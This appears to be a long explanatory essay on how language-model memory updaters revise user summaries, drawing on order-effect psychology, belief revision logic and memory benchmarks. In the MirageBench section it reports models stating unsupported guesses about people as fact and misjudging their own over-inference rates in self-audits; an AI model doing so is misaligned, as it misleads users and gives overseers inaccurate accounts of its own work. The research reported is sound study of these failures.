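*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant in which the point of comparison, R, is a minimum standard, so weak evidence for a belief can reduce confidence in it. An updater that expects experts to ask hard questions might then treat a mildly technical question as evidence that the person is a novice.

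An experiment with a criminal case supports only part of the table. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. People who judged the probability of guilt after every piece gave a final average of 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. For people who judged each set as a whole, order made no significant difference, although Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency for complex material. In a further experiment, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second all at once. They averaged 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, which was also not a significant difference. Recency may therefore depend on judging the latest evidence one piece at a time. If updaters behave similarly, one that runs after every message could favour recent evidence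 more than one that runs once a week.

Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if the defendant were innocent. In the group that judged the evidence piece by piece, final beliefs were close to those that exact updating would produce from these answers. Exact updating cannot create an order effect when the strength of each piece is fixed, so the order probably changed how strong the evidence seemed.

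Recency effects can also arise when people give too little weight to what they already believed. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, people saw eight coloured beads, one at a time, and estimated which of two boxes they came from. Their final estimates leaned towards the later beads. If a person keeps 90% of their existing belief at each step, measured in log odds, evidence from ten steps earlier has 35% of its original weight (0.9¹⁰). An updater that turns "probably" into a flat statement makes the opposite mistake of giving earlier evidence too much weight.

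Human experiments therefore suggest that a running summary will favour later evidence when the series is short and judged step by step. Primacy, where early evidence counts more, becomes more plausible if the series is long, if the updater strengthens its own conclusions, or if an existing entry changes how the updater reads new messages.

### When impressions reverse

A new fact can reverse even a strong first impression if it explains the earlier ones. In *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (2015), Mann and Ferguson told people about a man who had broken into two houses and damaged them, and people's implicit evaluations of him were negative. Those evaluations became positive after people learned that the houses had been on fire and that he had gone in to rescue children. Favourable news that did not explain the break-ins did not produce the same reversal.

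Mann and Ferguson found that implicit first impressions could be reversed, which was surprising because many psychologists thought such reactions changed slowly. *Investigating memory for faces based on emotional contextual information* cites earlier work suggesting that these impressions are especially hard to undo when they are negative. In Mann and Ferguson's research, the reversal still held three days later, but it required attention, and people heavily occupied with another task did not show it.

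The news that the statistician is preparing an introductory class is the equivalent of the fire. If her summary reads "asked for p-values explained from scratch", the updater can reinterpret that request in light of the class. If it reads "novice in statistics", there is no request to reinterpret, and the updater has to guess whether the entry came from one. One sentence about the class might do more to correct the impression of her than a hundred competent questions, but only if the summary has kept the request.

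### Trait lists and anchors in language models

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted Asch's trait lists for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two job candidates in each of 200 pairs had the same three good and three bad traits, with the good ones listed first for one candidate and last for the other. When both candidates were presented together, GPT-4o chose the one with the good traits first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini's choices were evenly split. Claude refused to choose every time, usually with the explanation that the candidates were identical.

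The models then rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5, and their ratings showed no primacy effect. This design is closer to Asch's experiment, in which each group heard only one list.

| Model | Higher rating with good traits first | Higher rating with good traits last | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

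When order made a difference, all three models usually favoured the later traits. They had to answer with only a number, without written reasoning, and assistants now run on much newer models. Even so, the direction of the effect changed between the two tasks, which shows that a model may have no fixed preference for early or late evidence.

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that primacy is unavoidable in language models. In most such models, each word can draw only on the words before it. The first word can therefore influence every later step, while the last can influence only what the model writes next. If attention is spread evenly over n words in a model with L layers, the total attention on the word at position j is

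Φ(j) = L × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)

This total falls as j increases. However, their primacy theorem proves only that reversing the order changes the output for at least one input. It does not prove that early text has more influence, since a model that always gave the most weight to the last word could also satisfy it.

Their experiments give more direct evidence. They tested 12 models on numerical questions, placing an irrelevant number in one of eight sentences of background text. The number generally affected answers more when it came earlier. The six models with published overall rates showed anchoring in 38% to 51% of trials.

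In a study of 289 people, Wu and colleagues found that anchors had a stronger effect when they came before the background text than after it. On an index where 0 means an estimate equal to the anchor, participants averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. The paper reports this difference as 0.52 standard deviations, within its predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. But its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.8, which is above that range, so the match with the theory is doubtful.

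All of these tests concern the position of text within a single prompt, not its age. An updater's prompt could place a year-old summary after today's messages. If models give more weight to text near the start, an old summary placed first has an advantage simply because of its position, which a developer can change.

### Confirmation bias in language models

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when an exception turns up. Each conversation starts with general rules about things with invented names, so that the model cannot rely on facts from its training, and then adds new facts one at a time. After each fact, the model answers whether a conclusion holds. In one type of problem, it also answers whether the fact made the conclusion stronger or weaker.

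The main measure is the model's accuracy when a new fact supports the conclusion minus its accuracy when a new fact defeats it, counting only turns where the model has just answered yes. On problems about general rules with exceptions, the gap was 0.94 for GPT-5.1, which answered correctly after only 3.5% of the defeating facts. Three of the four Gemma models had gaps below 0.1.

GPT-5-mini recognized 95.4% of the time that a defeating fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right answer about the conclusion itself only 20.3% of the time. An updater with this fault could correctly describe the question about mixed models as evidence against "novice" and still leave that entry in place.

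Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, cut the gap for Qwen3-32B from 0.67 to 0.01. But it does not reliably close the gap, because GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and had a gap of 0.67. GPT-5-mini had almost no gap on problems about properties that members inherit from their categories. It also kept its initial answer in only 2% of the rule-and-exception conversations where the correct answer changed, so its errors on single turns rarely became permanent. GPT-5.1 kept its initial answer in 43% of these conversations, and Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning did so in 48%.

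The gap may not always reflect confirmation bias. A model that repeated its last answer would handle every supporting fact correctly and every defeating fact wrongly, giving the largest possible gap without misreading any evidence. The gap also depends on the order of the questions. One Gemma model had no gap when it judged the conclusion first, but a gap of 0.26 when it first judged the effect of the new fact. Repetition and misreading would both keep the statistician labeled a "novice", but they need different remedies.

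### Where the comparison with people fails

The people in these experiments who changed their minds had seen the evidence and could remember at least some of it. In DERELAB, too, the earlier facts stayed in the conversation. In the update loop, however, the updater may see only the old summary and the new messages. Only experiments on memory systems can measure how much losing the earlier evidence changes the effect of the order in which evidence arrives.

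A summary can also be easier to correct than a human impression, because the updater itself retains nothing between calls. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard's participants could not erase the explanations they had built around a false score. If someone deletes "novice" from the summary, along with every entry that depends on it, the mistake can return only if the messages suggest it again or another part of the system has kept it.

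An updater is in some ways more like a doctor who inherits a colleague's notes than a person forming a first impression. It lacks two human reasons for favouring early evidence, because it has no pride in its earlier judgement and does not tire over a long series of messages. But a person may remember that their first impression was hasty, while an updater that reads "novice in statistics" has no memory of whether that judgement was hasty.

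## The case for keeping earlier conclusions, and what belief revision theory says

A summary that changed with every message would be of little use. Suppose one in five of the statistician's messages asks for something simple, because she is in a hurry or writing for students. An updater that always followed the latest message would classify her as a novice a fifth of the time and reverse itself at about a third of its updates. One that followed the majority of her last nine messages would be wrong only about 2% of the time. On this view, a summary is worth having because it resists stray evidence, even if it occasionally preserves an error as a result.

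Exact updating also keeps a well-supported conclusion when one piece of evidence points the other way. Ten technical questions, each three times as likely to come from an expert as from a novice, raise the odds that a user is an expert from even to 59,049 to 1 (3¹⁰). One simple request that is three times as likely to come from a novice lowers them to 19,683 to 1, so "expert" should stay. The conclusion is hard to overturn here because ten questions support it. In lock-in, an entry is hard to overturn just because it is already in the summary, so a "novice" entry based on one request is as hard to remove as one based on ten.

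Belief revision theory, a branch of logic that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs, starts from the principle of minimal change. *Dynamics of Beliefs* gives the common justification that information usually takes effort to obtain, so an agent should not discard it without a serious reason. When an assistant discards what it has learned about a user, much of the effort of replacing it falls on the user, who has to introduce herself again.

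### Expansion, contraction and revision

The standard theory is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, it represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows logically from them. There are three ways to change K:

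- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision combines the other two operations. The agent first removes the opposite of p, written ¬p, and then adds p:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Retracting "novice" is a contraction, because it removes the entry without putting "expert" in its place.

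The agent often has a choice about which belief to remove. Suppose K contains "she is a novice" and "novices never ask about mixed models", and the statistician then asks about mixed models. The agent has to give up one of the two beliefs. AGM settles such choices by ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, and the agent gives up the less entrenched one first. Gärdenfors proposed basing this ranking on explanatory power and overall informational value, so a belief isn't protected just because it is old. A general rule about novices would probably outrank an entry about one person, so the agent would give up "she is a novice".

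### Success and preservation

Two of AGM's postulates, the conditions that a rational revision must meet, matter most for the statistician:

- Success: p ∈ K * p. The agent always accepts the new sentence.
- Preservation: if ¬p ∉ K, then K ⊆ K * p. If the new sentence is logically consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them.

The second name comes from Lin's handbook chapter *Belief Revision Theory*. The Encyclopedia gives a slightly stronger version, called Vacuity, under which revising by a sentence consistent with existing beliefs is the same as simply adding it.

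Success gives an earlier entry no protection against a new statement that contradicts it. If the statistician writes "I am not a novice", the updater must add that statement and remove "novice", however long the entry has stood and however much evidence supports it. Defenders of stable summaries may find this too permissive, since people joke, exaggerate and paste in other people's words. Some later theories therefore drop Success. In semi-revision, the agent accepts a contradictory sentence only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. In Makinson's screened revision, a set of core beliefs is immune to change. Either approach would stop a joke from overwriting a well-supported entry, but under screened revision, an updater that counted "novice" as a core belief could never correct the mistake.

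Preservation is very conservative. "She asked about mixed models" is logically consistent with "she is a novice in statistics", because novices can ask about anything. Preservation therefore requires the updater to keep both, and even a hundred such questions would not remove the entry. In the *Personalization Mirage* pilot, the model had instructions to keep entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, a rule with much the same effect.

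AGM thus supports keeping "novice" only because it treats evidence as all or nothing. A message that favours "expert" by 3 to 1 does not contradict "novice", so AGM gives it no weight. That is a poor reason to keep the entry when the messages together make it very unlikely to be true.

The postulates also guarantee less stability than the phrase "minimal change" suggests. The Encyclopedia describes a rule that satisfies the postulates but erases every old belief whenever the new sentence contradicts any of them. An updater following this rule could delete a user's whole summary because she corrected the name of her city. To prevent this, some theorists also require revision to affect only beliefs relevant to the new information.

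### Preserving the result of an earlier mistake

Lin discusses two cases in which Preservation seems to give the wrong answer. In one, adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so she drops her beliefs about those two and keeps the one about Satie. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots.

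The new fact is consistent with everything she still believes. Preservation therefore requires her to keep believing that Satie is French, and it follows that all three are French. But she remembers once believing that Verdi was Italian, so it seems reasonable for her to suspect that all three might be Italian instead. An updater whose summary contained only "Verdi and Bizet are compatriots; Satie is French" would have no reason to suspect this.

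Lin's other case, "One's Embarrassing Past", is closer to a mistaken summary entry. Someone believes A and then learns B, which is compatible with A, but mistakenly comes to believe that A is false. Later, remembering this mistake, they learn an unrelated fact, C. Preservation requires them to keep the mistaken belief, because C does not contradict it. Lin thinks the rational response is to undo the mistake. He argues that this kind of case is a problem for every formal constraint in the field, because such constraints concern the logical relations between beliefs, not what the agent believes about its own past revisions.

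Most theorists avoid the problem of earlier mistakes by describing only perfectly rational agents, who never make them. This weakens the argument that AGM supports keeping summaries stable. An updater that wrote "novice" because of one request has already made an unsupported inference, so a rule for agents who never make mistakes does not require it to keep that label.

### Why repeated revision needs more rules

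AGM describes one change at a time, and Aravanis (2025) notes in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* that it offers little guidance on sequences of changes. The outcome of a revision depends on a ranking of the beliefs or of the possible situations. AGM determines which beliefs the agent holds after one revision, but it leaves most of the new ranking open and so does not settle the outcome of the next revision. Two agents with identical beliefs could therefore respond differently to the same message.

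Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the AGM postulates therefore permit improper responses to a series of observations. They added four more. Here p arrives first and q second:

- DP1: if q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. A more specific statement makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant.
- DP2: if q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. If the second statement contradicts the first, the agent ends up with the beliefs it would have had without the first.
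- DP3: if p ∈ K * q, then p ∈ (K * p) * q. If q alone would leave the agent believing p, then hearing p beforehand does not change that.
- DP4: if ¬p ∉ K * q, then ¬p ∉ (K * p) * q. Hearing p beforehand cannot cause the agent to reject p after hearing q.

DP2 rules out one kind of lock-in. If a user says that she is a novice and later says that she is not, the summary should be the same as if she had made only the second statement. But path dependence remains, because reversing the order of the two statements reverses the result. DP2 also does not apply to the statistician's technical questions, because they do not contradict the entry.

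### Natural and lexicographic revision

Many rules satisfy these four postulates. The two best known are natural revision and lexicographic revision. Both rank possible situations by plausibility, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked situations. When the agent receives new information p, natural revision moves only the most plausible situations where p is true to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. Lexicographic revision moves every situation where p is true above every situation where p is false.

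*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) compares the two using a story from Darwiche and Pearl about a red animal that at first looks like a bird. To adapt the story to the statistician, suppose her summary describes her as a novice and doesn't indicate what data she uses. She then mentions that she works with medical data.

| Rank | At the start | After natural revision | After lexicographic revision |
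|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novice, medical data; novice, other data | Novice, medical data | Novice, medical data |
| 2 | Expert, medical data; expert, other data | Novice, other data | Expert, medical data |
| 3 | | Expert, medical data; expert, other data | Novice, other data |
| 4 | | | Expert, other data |

Next she says she is not a novice, and the updater moves to the highest row that contains an expert. Under natural revision, that row includes both kinds of data, so the updater drops the fact that she works with medical data, although she never took it back. Under lexicographic revision, the updater keeps that fact.

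Natural revision is also path dependent here. If she first says that she is not a novice and then mentions the medical data, the summary ends up with both facts. So natural revision, the rule that changes the ranking least, can lose an accurate entry because of the order in which two compatible statements arrived.

Lexicographic revision fails in a different way, because it gives newer information complete priority. Booth and Meyer illustrate this with another animal story, which applies to the statistician too. Suppose the updater records that she asked for a simple explanation. It then adopts the rule "if she asked for a simple explanation, she is a novice". Finally, she says that she is not a novice. The three cannot all be true. Lexicographic revision keeps the two most recent, so it concludes that she never asked for a simple explanation.

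Favouring the newest information is a serious fault in a running summary. An inference always comes later than the message it interprets, so a system that follows this rule will discard the record of what a person wrote before it discards a guess about what she meant.

Booth and Meyer's proposal, restrained revision, gets both examples right. It moves the best situations to the top, as natural revision does, and elsewhere uses the new information only to break ties. But its result is disputed in a case where a detective believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then receives persuasive evidence against John, and later against Mary. Restrained revision leads to the conclusion that only Mary did it, while Darwiche and Pearl think the detective should conclude that both did. Whether an old belief should outweigh newer evidence seems to depend on how well each is supported,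 which a ranking by age alone doesn't take into account.

### Does the most conservative rule find the truth?

The rules above are meant to keep beliefs consistent, but consistent beliefs can still be false. In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets studied which rules eventually lead an agent to the truth whenever the observations make that possible. Lexicographic revision can do so if the initial ranking is suitable and the agent observes all the true data and nothing false. So can conditioning, which deletes every possibility that an observation rules out. Natural revision, also called minimal revision, cannot always do so.

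The result changes if some observations are false. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* shows that if there are finitely many errors and each is eventually corrected, lexicographic revision still succeeds in general, while conditioning and minimal revision do not. Conditioning fails because it never restores a possibility it has deleted.

*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) attributes the weakness of minimal revision to limited memory and a tendency to fall into cycles, though it also describes kinds of problems on which the rule works. These results concern idealized learners in the long run and don't show how quickly an updater would correct a mistake. But they do count against the claim that the most rational rule is the one that changes least. They also show how important correction is, and a user who never looks at her summary may never send the message that openly corrects "novice".

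### What the agent remembers about past changes

Revision rules also differ in how much of the past they use. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe a classification into three groups:

| Memory of past changes | What the next revision can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Current beliefs only | Full meet revision, which depends only on the current beliefs and the new information |
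| Partial | Current beliefs and some trace of how the agent reached them, but not enough to undo past changes | Natural and lexicographic revision |
| Full | The complete history of changes | Rules that keep every input |

A running summary made up of flat conclusions has almost no memory of this kind. Suppose two users' summaries both read "novice in statistics", one based on a single request and the other on two years of beginner's mistakes. An updater given the same text and the same new message in both cases has no basis for treating the two users differently. Hedged wording, counts and dates give the summary partial memory. A system that keeps all the original messages has full memory, but this helps only if the updater reads them.

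Partial memory may not be enough for an updater to return to having no opinion. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, proves that no revision rule can return to complete ignorance if it always accepts new information and changes nothing in response to a trivially true statement. He also proves that natural, lexicographic and restrained revision can never make two situations equally plausible once their plausibility differs. If "novice" and "expert" were the only possibilities, an updater using one of these rules could switch between them but never return to "unknown". It would need a separate operation, contraction, to retract the entry.

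Other rules can reach almost any state of belief, and Liberatore's proof for one family of them starts by clearing away all the old beliefs. He is not sure whether this step is just a mathematical trick, but he suggests it might reflect something real, since beliefs become entrenched over time and may be easier to wipe out entirely than to change. Rebuilding a summary applies the same idea.

### When the reason for a belief goes away

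Almeida and Casals point out that AGM has no internal way to mark where a belief came from. A related approach uses a belief base, which lists only the beliefs an agent holds independently of other beliefs. The agent's remaining beliefs are derived from these and disappear automatically when they lose their support.

The Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Abe and Bob, who both believe the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob believes that the party will back the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party backs it. When they learn the party will not back it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. A summary written before they learned this would have been identical for both men if it listed only what they expected the party and Smith to do.

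Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to keep track of the reasons for their beliefs. On a foundations theory, people should give up a belief when they no longer have reasons for it. On a coherence theory, a belief should be judged by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs, and the person may keep it without remembering why they first adopted it. Gilbert Harman defended a coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986), partly because people cannot remember the reasons for everything they believe. However, he held that people should give up a belief if they come to think their reasons for it were bad.

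Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) put the foundations approach into a computer program. As Almeida and Casals describe it, the program labels each belief IN or OUT and records which other beliefs justify it. When a justification fails, the program relabels the beliefs that depended on it. If it finds a contradiction, it traces the recorded justifications back to the assumptions responsible, instead of undoing the most recent assumptions first.

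For the statistician, a program of this kind could record "novice" with the justification "she asked for a beginner's explanation, and there is no sign that she asked on someone else's behalf". It could also record "needs worked examples" as depending on "novice". When she mentions that she is preparing an introductory class, the following would happen:

1. The justification for "novice" fails, because there is now a sign that she asked on someone else's behalf.
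2. "Novice" changes from IN to OUT.
3. "Needs worked examples" changes to OUT as well, unless it has some other support.
4. "Expert" stays OUT, because nothing justifies it.

If she had also said that she had never studied statistics, that second justification would keep "novice" IN, and the result is right in both cases.

Preparing a class fits poorly with being a novice, but people do sometimes teach subjects they hardly know, so a coherence theory can keep both entries. Harman's exception would remove "novice" only if the updater could tell that the entry was based on the request. The two theories therefore disagree only when the record of reasons is missing. In that case, a strict foundations theory would remove the entry as unsupported, and a coherence theory would keep it.

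AGM gives a similar answer. If K contains "novice" but nothing about the request, the news about the class is consistent with K, so Preservation requires keeping "novice". If K also contains "she asked on her own behalf", the news contradicts that belief, and the revision may remove "novice" too.

Truth maintenance also has limits. Her question about mixed models would not affect "novice" unless the program already linked such questions to expertise. The basic system does not weigh evidence, so one strong reason and ten weak ones count the same. And a strict rule against unsupported beliefs would delete many true ones, such as a note that a user is vegetarian, if the message it came from is gone. The argument for keeping earlier conclusions seems right for entries like this, since deleting them would lose useful facts and gain nothing.

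### Order and probability

Probability theory can deal with evidence that makes a claim more or less likely without settling it. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey described how to update when an experience changes the probability of some claim E but does not make it certain. The new probability of any other claim A is

P_new(A) = P(A | E) × P_new(E) + P(A | ¬E) × P_new(¬E)

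Here P(A | E) is the probability of A if E is true. Suppose 90% of novices and 20% of experts want worked examples. If a message raises the probability that the statistician is a novice to 75%, the probability that she wants worked examples becomes 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 72.5%.

When each input specifies a new probability, the result of Jeffrey's rule depends on the order of the inputs. Suppose the probability of "novice" starts at 50%, a simple request sets it to 75%, and a technical question sets it to 25%. The final probability is 75% if the simple request comes last and 25% if the technical question does.

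Hartry Field showed in *A Note on Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1978) that the order of the inputs doesn't matter if each input specifies how strongly the experience supports the claim, independently of what the agent believed before. Carl Wagner generalized this in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002), using Bayes factors, the amounts by which evidence multiplies the odds. In the example, the simple request multiplies the odds of "novice" by 3 and the technical question divides them by 3.

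| How each message enters | Simple request first | Technical question first |
|---|---|---|
| As a new probability of "novice" | 25% | 75% |
| As a strength of evidence | 50% | 50% |

The two methods differ because the amount of evidence implied by "set it to 25%" depends on the starting probability. Moving from 50% to 25% takes evidence of 3 to 1, but moving from 75% to 25% takes evidence of 9 to 1. An updater that re-estimates the probability that she is a novice after each message may therefore treat the same message as weak evidence in one order and strong evidence in another. If it instead estimated how many times more likely a novice would be than an expert to send each message, it could multiply those ratios in any order and get the same result.

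Daniel Garber raised a difficulty with Field's approach in 1980. If a person glances at the same object repeatedly in the same dim light, each glance seems to support the same conclusion to the same degree, yet a hundred glances should not make them certain. Multiplying the strengths is right only if each message adds something new. When a user writes "simple words only" out of habit, each repetition is like another glance in the same light. Order can matter again if the current summary affects how strong the updater thinks a message is, as in the biased reading described earlier.

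### What a summary should store

These theories suggest that an updater needs more than a list of conclusions. It should prioritize a record of what happened, such as "asked for p-values explained from scratch", over an interpretation of it, such as "novice in statistics". The Encyclopedia describes selective revision, in which the agent accepts only part of the new information. The agent first transforms the input p into f(p), which normally adds nothing to p. An updater that over-infers "novice" from a request instead adds information that the request didn't contain.

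If the updater does write an inference, it should also store where the inference came from and some measure of how strong it is. In 2008, Konieczny and Pino Pérez proposed an operation called improvement, which makes a claim more plausible without yet making it a belief. A similar operation could let the statistician's technical questions add up across conversations, even if each was too weak on its own to change the wording of her summary.

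Dates matter because of the distinction logicians draw between revision, which corrects beliefs about an unchanged world, and updating, which follows a change in the world. In the Encyclopedia's example, someone knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. She should conclude that there is no magazine if she learns that the table held a book all along, but not if she learns that someone has just put a book there. Similarly, if a new entry in a person's summary says "She knows mixed models", an old "novice" entry was a mistake if she already knew them when it was written, but is only outdated if she has learned them since.

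All this takes space, though perhaps less than expected. *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (2023) compares four ways of storing a complete plausibility ranking and finds that a history of lexicographic revisions is the most compact. According to *Can we forget how we learned?* (2024), some of these histories are very short and others very long. Both results concern formal logic, but they suggest that a short log of what a user said could preserve more than a polished summary of the same length.

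### Objections to treating prose as logical beliefs

Belief revision theories deal with sentences in a formal language, whereas a summary is a piece of writing. In the statistician's case, the most important difference is that belief revision starts from an input with a definite meaning, while an updater has to decide what a message shows. AGM applies only after the updater has turned "explain this as you would to a beginner" into "she is a novice", and by then the updater has already made the mistake.

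Contradiction is also less clear in ordinary language, and AGM applies quite different rules depending on whether new information contradicts the old beliefs. "Novice" is vague, so fitting a mixed model might contradict it on one reading but not on another. An updater could therefore remove the entry or keep it, and satisfy both Success and Preservation either way. Many entries are also generalizations that allow exceptions. For example, one request for a long answer does not refute "prefers short answers".

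Belief sets also fit a written summary poorly because they are logically closed. A belief set includes every consequence of its members, so it is infinite, and a single contradiction makes it include every sentence in the language. A page of prose can call someone a novice in one paragraph and praise her command of mixed models in another without implying unrelated claims. Belief bases fit better, because they are usually finite and can contain a contradiction without losing the distinctions between their other beliefs.

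AGM also requires logically equivalent inputs to have the same effect. A language model may respond differently to "I am not a novice" and "it is false that I am a novice". It may also produce different summaries from identical text, because models usually sample their words partly at random.

*On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual postulates are so loose that many different updating methods satisfy all of them. It proposes stricter postulates that leave exactly one result, so that agents with the same beliefs and evidence will always agree. But the method needs a precise ordering of possibilities for both the old beliefs and the new evidence, and somebody or something would first have to extract those orderings from the statistician's messages.

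## The case that invention, loss and drift do more harm

On the third view, invention, loss and drift do most of the harm, and resistance to revision is a secondary problem. An updater that weighed every message correctly, in any order, and promptly corrected old mistakes could still write poor summaries if it kept making new ones. It might add that the statistician is probably a student, drop the fact that she works with medical data, and turn "asked for a simple explanation" into "finds maths stressful". A model can invent an entry whatever order the messages arrive in. Losing a detail is the opposite of keeping an entry too long, and drift means that an entry changes too easily.

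### Invention at the first write

MirageBench, the benchmark in *The Personalization Mirage*, measures how often models make claims about a person that go beyond the evidence. It has 150 invented people, each with 15 attributes such as job, diet and living situation. The model under test receives only three facts about each person, usually their job and a hobby or two. It then performs six tasks: writing a dating profile, planning a weekend away, writing a letter of recommendation, choosing a $100 birthday present, describing the person's home and saying what stresses them most.

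The researchers tested 12 models. A judge model that was not among them, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four classes:

| Class | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Someone who went climbing last weekend enjoys climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Someone still watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | A software engineer has a modern, functional home | 10.5% |
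| Fabricated | Someone who climbs and has a cat wants an adventurous partner | 31.1% |

The last two classes count as over-inference. The over-inference rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference.

These rates describe answers to users, and a stored summary may contain far fewer inventions. Describing a stranger's home from three facts about climbing and a cat requires a model to make things up, and 57.8% of the claims in that task were over-inferences. The rate was 27.0% for the birthday present, which a model can choose from a stated hobby. The judge counted unsupported claims even when the task called for them. Updating a summary doesn't require such guesses, so Dash and colleagues' figure of 9% for weakly supported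 or unsupported ChatGPT memories may be a better guide to what an updater writes.

The same models did much better when the researchers asked them directly what they could infer. Each model listed what it could conclude from the three facts, marked each claim as stated or inferred, and explained its reasoning. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect, on average 38.6 percentage points below the over-inference rate in the tasks. The comparison is loose, because a claim can be correct but unsupported. Still, the gap suggests that models often write down as fact what they would mark as a guess if they had to justify it.

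Each model also audited its own answers. Qwen3-8B labelled 13.0% of its claims as over-inferences, while the judge labelled 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 erred in the other direction, labelling 58.2% against the judge's 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those with lower self-reported rates tended to have higher rates according to the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no real relationship.

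The audit was more useful within a single model. Given one answer from the half with more over-inference and one from the half with less, it ranked them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could therefore use an updater's self-audit to choose which of its entries to check first, but not to decide which company's model invents least.

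### What happened over eight rounds

The pilot experiment in *The Personalization Mirage* tracked what happened to inferences after models first recorded them. Each model started with three facts about a person. In each of eight rounds, it received a new message and updated a profile whose headings included preferences, personality and predictions. The pilot used only two invented people, and its instructions, quoted earlier, favoured keeping entries.

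| Model | Inferred attributes after round 1 | After round 8 | Removed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.5 | 125.0 | 0.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.5 | 121.5 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 104.5 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 50.5 | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.5 | 23.5 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 14.5 | 15.0 | 81.6% |

Each round, the five models whose profiles grew fastest added about 10 to 15 inferred attributes and removed 0.4% to 5% of existing ones. If every entry were equally likely to be removed, an entry in GPT-5.5's profile would have a 97% chance of surviving seven more updates (0.996⁷), while an entry in Qwen3-8B's would have less than a 3% chance of surviving three. The counts include reasonable inferences, so not all of GPT-5.5's 125 entries were mistakes.

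The low removal rates fit the hardening view, but the models had instructions to keep entries, and the researchers did not vary the order of the messages. For nine of the 12 models, the number of inferences rose at an almost constant rate, which fits the invention view better. Loss looks like the bigger danger in the two small models that removed 70% to 82% of their entries each round, although some of the removed entries may have come back in different words.

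The researchers saw no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. This is the pilot's best evidence of resistance to revision, since the instructions allowed removal after a direct contradiction. In their example, GPT-5.5 wrote "urban professional lifestyle" in round 2 and kept it after the person described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in round 7. The later message counts against the entry, but earlier visits might have been for work, so it is not a direct contradiction and the model arguably followed its instructions. The paper does not report how many messages directly contradicted an entry, so it is hard to tell how often a model should have withdrawn one.

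### Missing entries and missed updates

Missing entries can make a memory system look resistant to revision. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested memory systems on long conversations with 20 simulated users. It separately checked whether each system stored the right entries, updated them when the user's life changed, and answered questions correctly. No more than 62% of what any system stored was accurate. Most systems missed over half of the updates, but they almost never made a wrong one. Chen and colleagues attribute the missed updates mainly to the systems never having stored the old facts, which left nothing to update.

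The results partly support this. With the shorter histories, MemOS stored 74% of the entries it should have and made 62% of the updates correctly, while Memobase stored 15% and made 5%. But with longer histories, Supermemory stored 53% of the entries and made only 17% of the updates, so missing entries can't explain all the failed updates. The test, like another benchmark, STALE, concerns outdated entries, and these systems store separate facts instead of rewriting one summary.

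Memory systems that lose less can also store more inventions. Chen and colleagues had the assistant mention false details about the user, which the user neither confirmed nor denied. MemOS stored the largest number of true entries but ignored only 45% of the false details. Memobase ignored 81% of them, but it also ignored most of the true entries.

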